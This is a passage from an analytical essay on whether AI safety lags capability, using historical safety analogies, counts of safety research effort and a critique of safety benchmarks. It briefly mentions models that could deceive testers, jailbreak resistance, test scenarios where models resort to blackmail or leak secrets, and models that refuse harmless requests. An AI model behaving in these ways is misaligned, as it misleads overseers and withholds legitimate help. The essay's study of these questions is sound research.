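|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million |
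| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million |

Airline passengers' risk of dying roughly halved every decade, and the improvement didn't slow. Airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019. At the 1968–77 death rate, nearly 13,000 of them would have died, compared with about 330 at the 2018–22 rate.

Much of this came from investigating crashes and fixing their causes. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing everyone on board. Airlines stopped flying the Comet, and the Royal Navy recovered wreckage from the seabed. British engineers then put another Comet's cabin in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights because the metal had cracked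 from fatigue, a fault that later manufacturers could then design against.

Other corrections changed how people worked. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, after a captain began his take-off without clearance. Airlines later trained junior crew to challenge their captains, and controllers adopted stricter wording for take-off instructions. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, so the industry can learn from errors that didn't cause any deaths.

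The process can fail, especially under competition. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus, and the plane's software could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, in October 2018. They grounded it worldwide only after a second crash, less than five months later, brought the deaths to 346.

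Aviation could learn from its accidents because each one was limited in scale and left evidence. Under international rules, investigators look for causes rather than assign blame, and regulators can ground a whole fleet. Airliner designs also stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash protects passengers for a long time.

AI meets some of these conditions. Most failures so far have been limited, and developers can log exactly what a model did. They can also correct a model much faster than carmakers can replace cars. Kahane notes that it takes years to show that even a very effective device works, and many more for it to reach most vehicles on the road. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days. But developers can do this only while they control every copy, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

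The other conditions are weaker for AI. California and the European Union require developers to report some serious incidents, but AI has no equivalent of aviation's long-established crash investigators, who can demand records and publish the cause of a crash. A log shows what a model did but often doesn't show why. Developers may also replace a model before researchers have understood its faults.

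AI developers could plausibly make their systems safer after failures such as bad medical advice or leaked data, as happened in aviation after crashes, but not after a failure that killed everyone or left nobody able to correct the system.

### Nuclear weapons and reactors

The United States had nuclear weapons for seventeen years before it began fitting them with electronic locks. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, later concluded that only one simple switch had prevented a major catastrophe. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe so that they couldn't be used without a code.

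Officials were slow to ask for these locks, but once they did, engineers invented them within a few years. Some commanders worried that a lock might stop a weapon from working in war. Their worry resembles the alignment tax, since they saw the protection as a possible loss of performance.

No nuclear weapon has exploded by accident or in war since 1945, but this record of about 80 years is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of such an explosion were 3.7% every year, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.963⁸⁰, or about 5%. The record makes annual risks much higher than 3.7% unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether safety was good or we were moderately lucky.

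Safety didn't lag behind in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. It had rods that absorbed neutrons and stopped the reaction. A man with an axe stood ready to cut the rope holding an emergency rod, and others waited above with buckets of cadmium solution. A reactor that nobody can control is useless, and when a technology depends on control to work, its builders have their own reasons to develop that control early.

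Protections that only matter in an accident were adopted less readily. Western companies generally enclosed their power reactors in strong containment buildings, starting in the 1950s. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no full containment, largely because of cost, and its explosion in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. Soviet engineers had learned from tests at another plant in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase this type of reactor's power. Secrecy kept the warning from many operators, and the fault contributed to the disaster.

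About thirty people died within months of the Chernobyl explosion, and UN agencies estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people might eventually die from the radiation. The research site Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, even including Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal. Most deaths from coal are caused by air pollution, which gets much less attention than a reactor explosion.

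### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Before the first nuclear test, physicists faced a danger they couldn't study by trial and error. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If that released enough energy to fuse the surrounding nuclei too, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone.

Hans Bethe soon calculated that a bomb was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Hot air would gain energy from fusion and lose energy by radiating it away. If the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature the bomb could produce, the reaction would die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a report for Los Alamos and found that the losses were larger, even on assumptions that favoured ignition.

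*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the Trinity nuclear test of July 1945 with OpenAI's release of GPT-4. The physicists' report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere ended by calling further work "highly desirable", and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 similarly said that more research was needed on whether the model could replicate itself. Häggström writes that the test went ahead despite the physicists' doubts, but the report he quotes was written in 1946, after the test. Those who approved the test relied on earlier calculations and on a consensus that ignition was very unlikely. Häggström is still right that they accepted some uncertainty about a risk to everyone.

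Los Alamos correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but it badly underestimated the yield of a later bomb. In 1954 it expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and the bomb yielded 15, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. An error that large in the ignition calculation, in the wrong direction, could have killed everyone.

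The physicists also knew which reaction they were afraid of, and could use established physics to put a limit on it. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate the highest capability at which a model is safe. Häggström argues that tests can't determine it either, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet, and a clever enough model could deceive them.

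### The pause on recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists put protection in place before any known harm had occurred. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two different viruses. Berg had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into bacteria related to those in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks.

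About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Ordinary laboratory practice would be enough for the safest work, while riskier work would need sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Researchers would not do the most dangerous experiments. The weakened bacteria still had to be developed, so some experiments had to wait for them. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as evidence suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

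The pause worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and most American ones depended on government grants. The research also had hardly any commercial market yet, so waiting meant little lost revenue. AI companies have customers, investors and close rivals, which makes a similar pause much harder.

It is also unclear how much harm the pause prevented. No known outbreak has come from recombinant DNA, but that may be because the experiments were safe all along. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later thought the fears had been groundless. The conference also set aside biological weapons, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme to make them. The biologists therefore showed that a small field can slow down for safety, but not that it can stop someone who wants to make weapons.

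### Does attack develop faster than defence?

That last problem worries the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, he claims that attack technologies develop faster than defences in every area of society, partly because complexity makes systems easier to attack and harder to protect. For most of history people could survive this, because even a terrible attack did limited damage. But he argues that as technology increases the damage an attacker can do, a small group may eventually be able to destroy the human species, and that if this becomes possible, it will eventually happen.

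Schneier asserts the general claim without comparing rates of progress, and there are exceptions even in his own field. AES, an encryption method that the US government adopted in 2001, has withstood more than two decades of public attempts to break it, although attackers have often got around it by stealing passwords. His argument also fits hijacking and hacking better than car crashes, because the forces that a seat belt protects against don't adapt to defences as attackers do. Misaligned AI could resemble either kind of threat, depending on whether it makes ordinary mistakes or works against its operators.

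A common reply is that safety engineering is itself technological progress. *Do you think fast progress is dangerous?*, a post on a forum about progress, proposes a "seat belt test". It argues that inventing the seat belt ten years earlier would have saved thousands of lives, so slowing technology down could be more dangerous than speeding it up. The post adds that one technology rarely gets far ahead of the rest because inventions depend on each other, which is why the Romans, for example, could not have built an atomic bomb.

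A reader answered that cars had been around for decades before seat belts became common, so car technology did get far ahead of car safety. The example supports the uncontroversial claim that faster progress in safety saves lives, but it doesn't show that faster progress in everything would. If engineers had invented the seat belt ten years earlier but also made cars twice as fast, more people could have died. The Manhattan Project is also a poor example for the post, because it produced nuclear weapons long before anyone developed reliable locks for them.

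### What can these cases prove?

These cases were not chosen at random. Writers on AI risk pick nuclear weapons because the danger is famous, and anyone looking for an example of safety lagging behind will find the seat belt. Other technologies had protection from the start. One is the passenger lift, which few people mention because there was no disaster to remember. In 1854, Elisha Otis demonstrated a brake that stopped a lift from falling if its rope broke, three years before his company installed its first passenger lift.

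Suppose safety lagged disastrously in 20 out of 100 technologies. If historians remember 18 of those but only 8 of the other 80, about 70% of the cases they remember will show a disastrous lag, although the true share is 20%. A commenter on Schneier's post similarly points out that programmers worked hard to fix the year 2000 computer bug in time, and get little credit because so little went wrong. A fair test would be to list powerful technologies without looking at their safety records, then find out when the protections for each were introduced. Until someone does that, the known cases can show that long lags happen and some of the reasons why, but not how common they are.

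The list is also biased in the opposite direction, because if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to include it. Most of the protections in past cases came from studying people who had died. The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere is the closest case to a first failure that nobody could correct. That danger turned out not to exist, so the case doesn't show how well people would manage a real one.

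A run of successes would be weak evidence that safety precautions are adequate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to each new model, because the risks add up. At 2% per release, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%, yet each release before the fatal one would look like more evidence that the developers had been careful enough.

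## How much effort goes into safety compared with capability?

Safety makes up a small share of AI research by every published estimate. Most estimates fall between 1% and 13%, and much of the spread comes from disagreement about what counts as safety.

The broadest count is *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing. It put safety at about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only papers on generative AI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts the people who work at safety organisations. The best-known figure for computing power comes from a *New Yorker* investigation of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people. The magazine reported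 that the team got around 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to a Tech Brew summary from April 2026.

| Measure | What counts as safety | Period | Safety's share | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-language AI articles (ETO) | Almost anything linked to AI safety or security | 2019–2024 | About 3% | False positives; no secret or Chinese-only work |
| Papers at three leading conferences | Safety of advanced AI, including misalignment | 2019 and 2026 | 0.3% and 8.3% | No blog posts or company reports; 2026 incomplete |
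| Generative AI papers (Strauss and colleagues) | Safety and reliability | January 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% | Selected companies and universities |
| Technical staff (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) | Full-time equivalents at listed organisations | 2025 | Unknown (about 620 people) | Some guesswork; no matching count of capability staff |
| Grants and government money | Announced programmes | 2023–2026 | Unknown | Different purposes and periods |
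| OpenAI's computing power (Tech Brew) | One team's allocation | 2023–2024 | 1–2% | Second-hand; leaves out other safety teams |

### Papers

ETO wrote its own definition of safety research because the field has no authoritative journal or accepted standard for what it includes. It then trained a model to find matching articles in a large collection of publications, but the model sometimes selects articles that don't match.

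Safety made up about 3% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024, based on ETO's newer data. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which was 21% of the world total, so the total was about 56,000. The same calculation gives roughly 1.85 million articles for AI as a whole. Safety made up 4.5% of American AI articles but only 1.5% of Chinese ones. The rise from 2% to 3% between the two editions isn't reliable evidence of growth, because ETO also improved its underlying data, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

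Growth within the newer edition is better evidence. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of American AI safety articles grew by 66%, compared with 35% for all American AI articles. In China the figures were 365% and 119%. Safety grew faster than AI as a whole in all nine countries for which ETO lists both numbers. Even so, safety's share of American AI research rose by only about a quarter in five years.

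Much of that AI research has nothing to do with powerful general systems. For example, nearly 200,000 of the articles are about medicine, more than three times the number about safety. Research on large language models may be a better comparison, and the number of articles on them grew by 886% over the same period. ETO's last worldwide growth figure for safety was 312%, for 2018 to 2023. The periods differ by a year, but safety research seems to have grown faster than AI research in general and more slowly than research on the models that cause most of the concern.

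The share has risen much faster at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2019, 9 of their 2,701 accepted papers (0.3%) were about safety, compared with 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, before NeurIPS. Most of the growth has happened since 2023, when there were 101 safety papers. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, using a narrower definition of safety than ETO's that leaves out work on fairness and factual errors. From 2019 to 2024 the conference share was 1.9%, lower than ETO's 3%, as one would expect from the narrower definition.

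As before, whether safety is catching up at these conferences depends on whether we measure the ratio or the difference between the numbers of papers. The conferences published 299 other papers for every safety paper in 2019 and only 11 in 2026. But the difference grew, because their annual output rose over that period by about 8,300 other papers and only 990 safety papers.

Strauss and colleagues found the highest share, 12.5% (1,178 of 9,439 papers). Their count includes work on reliability as well as safety. They drew their papers from leading AI companies and universities, so the share doesn't represent AI research as a whole.

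### People and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 620 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and perhaps 500 more in policy and other non-technical safety work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The non-technical figure is less reliable because at many of these organisations only some of the staff work on AI safety, and the post's author guessed the fraction. A reader also objected that the non-technical list included Google DeepMind but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

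Technical staff therefore roughly doubled in three years, while safety papers at the three conferences increased fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. The safety organisations can't have written most of those papers. In 2019 five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, but in 2026 only about one in six were. Most of the growth came from other researchers, who either took up safety topics or started describing their existing work as safety. Relabelling existing work would raise the count without adding any effort.

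Nobody has a matching count of capability researchers. Grace and colleagues invited about 18,000 people who had published at leading AI venues to take their survey, which would mean roughly one technical safety worker for every thirty published researchers. This comparison is very rough because many of the 18,000 don't work on frontier models, and many engineers who work on those models never publish.

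The companies could supply better numbers, but they mostly haven't. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) answered a survey that asked how many technical staff worked on safety. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size. Anthropic later announced that it was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, but that number is hard to judge without knowing how many people work on everything else.

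The index can't fill this gap, because it grades companies' practices. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

Money is harder to compare than papers, because the announced sums cover different periods and purposes. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety grants over five months. Both sums are far smaller than the roughly $250 billion that companies and investors put into AI worldwide in 2024. But that total includes spending on data centres, takeovers and the companies' own safety teams, so dividing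 either sum by it doesn't give safety's share of research spending.

One donor could substantially increase funding for safety research. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company, promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year, as the first part of a $25 billion commitment. The money is for health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. OpenAI didn't specify in its survey answer how the foundation will divide the money. If a tenth of the $1 billion went to safety research, that would be $100 million, two and a half times Open Philanthropy's planned round.

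### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team never got close to that amount. Its account came from about six people who knew the team's work. They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, and one said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to the article, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

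OpenAI may not have broken the promise by then. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, a small allocation after ten months was consistent with the promise. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it still had about 25 members, so the team could not receive the rest.

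The *New Yorker*'s figure of 1% to 2% fits Kahn's account. The magazine also reported that the team had to use the oldest hardware. The two reports may share sources, so they aren't necessarily independent.

OpenAI said it had moved the superalignment researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought this could turn out well but that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers may find it easier to influence the people training the models if they work alongside them, but a team without its own budget is much harder for outsiders to track. By August 2024, about half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left the company, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024).

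It is unclear whether OpenAI now gives safety far more than 2% of its computing power, or less. In 2026 it told the Future of Life Institute about eight areas of safety work, including interpretability, oversight and the automation of alignment research, but it gave no headcount. AI companies in general have become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives their average score on a transparency index as 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, and reports major gaps in what they disclose about computing power.

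### Why a third?

In a May 2024 *Science* article, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 other researchers asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited an estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety, and listed unsolved problems such as overseeing systems more capable than the people checking them. They described a third as comparable to what goes to capability, but didn't calculate it from the problems they listed.

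A simple model shows when a third would be right. Suppose extending the safety range by one step costs *r* times as much as extending the capability frontier by one step. To advance both at the same pace, a developer has to spend *r*/(1 + *r*) of its budget on safety.

| Cost of a safety step compared with a capability step | Share of budget needed to keep pace |
|---|---|
| One twentieth | 5% |
| Half | 33% |
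| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 67% |

A third is therefore the right share if safety is half as expensive as capability. Yudkowsky's claim that a careful project takes 50% longer gives the same fraction, because the extra time is a third of the total, but his claim is about serial time rather than budgets. Nobody has measured *r* for AI, and it probably changes as models become more capable. The model also assumes that safety only has to keep pace. A developer that is already behind would have to spend a larger share until it caught up.

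The proposal is reasonable even without an exact calculation, because if safety gets 3% and the right share is anywhere between 10% and 60%, aiming for a third is a large improvement. A more serious difficulty is that the field may not be able to use the money. Going from 3% to a third means multiplying the safety budget by eleven. If staff grew in proportion, the 620 technical workers would become nearly 7,000, with few experienced people to supervise them. Discoveries that have to be made in sequence would also take as long as before.

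Some of the benefit would come from spending less on capability. If a company's research budget stayed the same while safety's share rose from 3% to a third, its capability budget would fall by about 31%. That cut would slow capability progress even if the extra safety research achieved nothing. However, a company could meet the target by relabelling existing work as safety, so a funder would need a definition of safety research strict enough to prevent this.

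### Why effort is weak evidence of progress

Problems differ widely in how much work they need. Three physicists wrote the main report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, whereas making cars safer took many thousands of engineers, regulators and police officers several decades. If alignment is like the atmosphere problem, 3% of AI research is more than enough, but if it is harder than car safety, a third of AI research may be too little.

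The counts also miss a lot of the safety work that companies do as part of running a product. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses a powerful reasoning model to review what its internal coding agents do and alert staff to suspicious actions. This takes computing power and could catch a dangerous system, but it produces no paper and may not be part of any research budget. The same is true of engineers' work to block stolen accounts or prevent model theft.

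Some work that counts as safety research has little to do with severe harm. In ETO's data, 9% of IBM's AI articles are about safety, compared with 7% for both Microsoft and Meta. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and household appliances, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Both publish much of their safety research on their own websites, so a count of academic articles can easily miss it.

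Even under the narrower definition, safety research is spread very unevenly across subjects. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Only 9 were about AI control and 3 about biological risks. Researchers publish more on those two subjects elsewhere, and interpretability may turn out to matter more than either. But the institute's reviewers questioned how much companies rely on interpretability, because "detection is not prevention". Another 457 papers were about alignment training. Some of that training also makes models more useful to customers, so it is hard to say how much of the effort is for safety.

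In ETO's earlier count, the average AI safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. That suggests other researchers find the work interesting or useful, but a widely cited paper can describe a danger without reducing it.

Very low effort is stronger evidence about a company's progress in safety research than high effort is. The institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. A company without one can still use methods its rivals publish, but is unlikely to discover many of its own.

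## Can safety progress be measured separately from capability?

Papers, staff and budgets show how much effort goes into AI safety. To find out whether that effort is working, researchers test models on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and compare the scores over time.

A model's score on a safety benchmark can rise simply because the model is more capable. Suppose a benchmark asks about common misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A larger model trained on more text will make fewer mistakes, even if its developer did no safety work. The developer could still publish the higher score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this kind of misrepresentation safetywashing and measured how many benchmarks make it possible.

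### Capabilities externalities

Two members of that team, Hendrycks and Mazeika, had described the underlying problem two years earlier in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which compares three models. Model B scores higher than model A on a safety measure but is no more capable. Model C scores higher than A on the safety measure and is also more capable. Its extra capability is a capabilities externality, meaning an increase in general capability caused by work intended to improve safety. Model B is clearly an improvement on A, but model C might not be, because a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it has bad goals, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

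Researchers trained models on human feedback to make them follow people's preferences, but people prefer smarter answers, so the training also made the models better at summarising and writing code. Work on capability can also improve safety. Developers pretrain models on large general datasets to make them more accurate, and this also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring.

Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to report how their methods affect both safety and capability. In their example, more accurate image classifiers were generally better at detecting unfamiliar images, but some methods improved this ability without a matching gain in accuracy.

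They also suggest that cautious researchers avoid capabilities externalities as far as possible, but companies have the least commercial reason to fund work that meets this stricter standard.

### How the study worked

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, and separately analysed 27 base models. All were openly available, and the chat models ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters.

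They first gave each model a single capability score. They took its results on 12 benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. The resulting capability scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

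Next, they scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the capability score. The correlation is 1 if models rank in the same order on safety and capability, −1 if the order is reversed, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. Pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.68 on average. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low.

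These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
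| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. Some had little relation to it, and a few got worse as it increased. The safety benchmarks included QuALITY, which researchers had used in experiments on how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

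The negative result for WMDP was almost inevitable, because the benchmark tests knowledge of dangerous subjects and gives a model a lower safety score the more it knows. It doesn't measure whether the model would share that knowledge with a user.

Whether safety appears separate from capability can depend as much on the metric as on the property being measured. Calibration, for example, means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. But the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error where lower is better, is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, because it also depends on accuracy. When Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, it correlated with accuracy at 0.96. With a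 measure that only compares confidence and accuracy, the correlation was 0.20.

TruthfulQA's correlation with capability also depends on how truthfulness is measured. The correlation was 0.81 when models chose answers from a list, but 0.33 when they wrote their own. A model writing its own answers can stay truthful by saying "I have no comment", which takes little ability. When the score also required answers to be informative, the correlation was 0.73.

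### An example with four models

Suppose a developer has released models A, B and C with the same safety training, and now releases model D with a new kind. The developer announces that the new training raised the safety score from 60 to 70.

| Model | Capability | Safety score | Score expected from capability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
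| D | 80 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

Among the first three models, safety scores rose 10 points for every 20 points of capability. D is 20 points more capable than C, so it would probably have scored 70 on safety with the old training, the same as it scored with the new. D scored 10 points higher than C, but capability predicts that whole gain. If D had scored 78, the new training would have added 8 points. If it had scored 66, the developer could still have announced a 6-point improvement, although D would be 4 points below the trend.

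The Spearman correlation is exactly 1 in all three cases, because D is the most capable model and has the highest safety score each time. A high correlation is therefore a reason to suspect that a rising score may come from capability alone, but it doesn't show that a particular safety method had no effect.

The adjustment can also hide real progress. In the case where D scores 78, drawing the trend line through all four models instead of the first three makes it steeper. D's expected score rises to 75.6, and its 8-point gain shrinks to 2.4. This happens because the most capable model also had the best safety training, so most of the improvement is counted as an effect of capability. Developers often improve capability and safety training at the same time. A fairer test would train two copies of D, one with the new safety training and one without.

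### Do the results hold for newer models?

The models in the study are now old, and all were open. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest later check, and it is a partial replication. They ran 53 open and closed models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight on which the models barely differed or the answers were hard to mark reliably.

Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other, though some of the correlations were positive and others negative. This supports the original finding. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't depend on one generation of models.

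BBQ, a widely used test of bias, illustrates the problem. In a typical question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

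They also found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often ranked models' safety differently, a problem that adjusting for capability wouldn't solve. Sometimes the scoring method affected the results more than the property being tested, and benchmarks scored by another AI model tended to produce similar rankings whatever they were meant to test. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer could therefore raise its model's refusal score by making the model unhelpful, without improving its capability or making it much safer.

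Results for agents, AI systems that use tools and take actions, are less settled. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks, notes preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. But Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that such patterns can depend heavily on which models are in the sample. In fictional scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail or leak secrets, the correlation between capability and good behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models. It was −0.16 when they expanded the sample to 40, though the difference between the two figures could have been due to chance.

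Correlations measured on only a few models can mislead. Among seven models, those best at recognising harmless behaviour seemed worst at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The original study had 26 chat models, eight of which were different sizes of Qwen-1.5. Even if the models were independent, a measured correlation of 0.3 in a sample of that size would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The study's strongest results are probably reliable, but its 0.4 cutoff between "low" and "high" correlations is much less so.

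### What the correlations can't settle

A safety property can protect people even if it is only a by-product of capability. If a more capable chatbot stops recommending a dangerous combination of medicines, patients benefit whether or not a safety team contributed. Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems have fewer accidents of this kind, but they advise safety researchers to work on problems that won't disappear as models grow.

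This is reasonable advice about priorities, but measuring the safety lag requires knowing how safe the systems are, and removing the effect of capability shows only what safety work has added. If models became safer simply by becoming more capable, the safety range would grow too, and the full improvement would count.

A correlation between capability and safety across models doesn't show that greater capability makes models safer. The most capable models usually come from companies that also spend the most on safety training, so either could explain their high safety scores. Wang and colleagues compared models from the same developer, which removes some of the differences between companies. The correlation was then sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging −0.14 for the blackmail scenarios and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. Among models with similar capability scores, safety also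 varied by developer. This evidence is weak because each company contributed only a few models, but it suggests that developers' choices affect safety.

The original study also hints that training can weaken the link between safety and capability, so the link is not a fixed property of a benchmark. Among base models, the correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −0.79, probably because a more capable base model is better at continuing any text, including harmful text. Among chat models, the correlation was −0.31.

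Experiments on a single model are better evidence of cause. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* proposes such a check.

The 2025 paper suggests giving a model a different personality, such as a less agreeable one, and retesting it. If its safety score changes while its general knowledge stays the same, the benchmark is probably measuring more than competence. OpenAI's experiment with conversations that rewarded truthfulness and openness to correction was a stronger test because it compared two models trained with the same computing power.

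A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. Wang and colleagues found a less extreme case in R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models. A benchmark can also measure something real and separate from capability, such as stereotypes, without showing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

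For the same reason, the study doesn't justify its harshest conclusion, that theoretical work on alignment is counterproductive. Its main evidence is that scores on popular alignment benchmarks correlate with capability. But those benchmarks measure which answers people prefer, while the theorists worry about systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. The results discredit the benchmarks as tests for that problem, but don't show whether the theorists are right to worry about it.

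### What would a valid measure need?

To measure the lag, researchers would have to choose a particular harm and a safety standard for it, then test models of different capability against that standard. Suppose the most capable model that meets the standard in January 2025 is only as capable as the frontier models of January 2024. The lag is then 12 months. If the most capable model that passes in January 2026 matches the frontier models of July 2024, the lag has grown to 18 months. This method would tend to overstate the lag, because developers may know how to make a safer system than any they have built.

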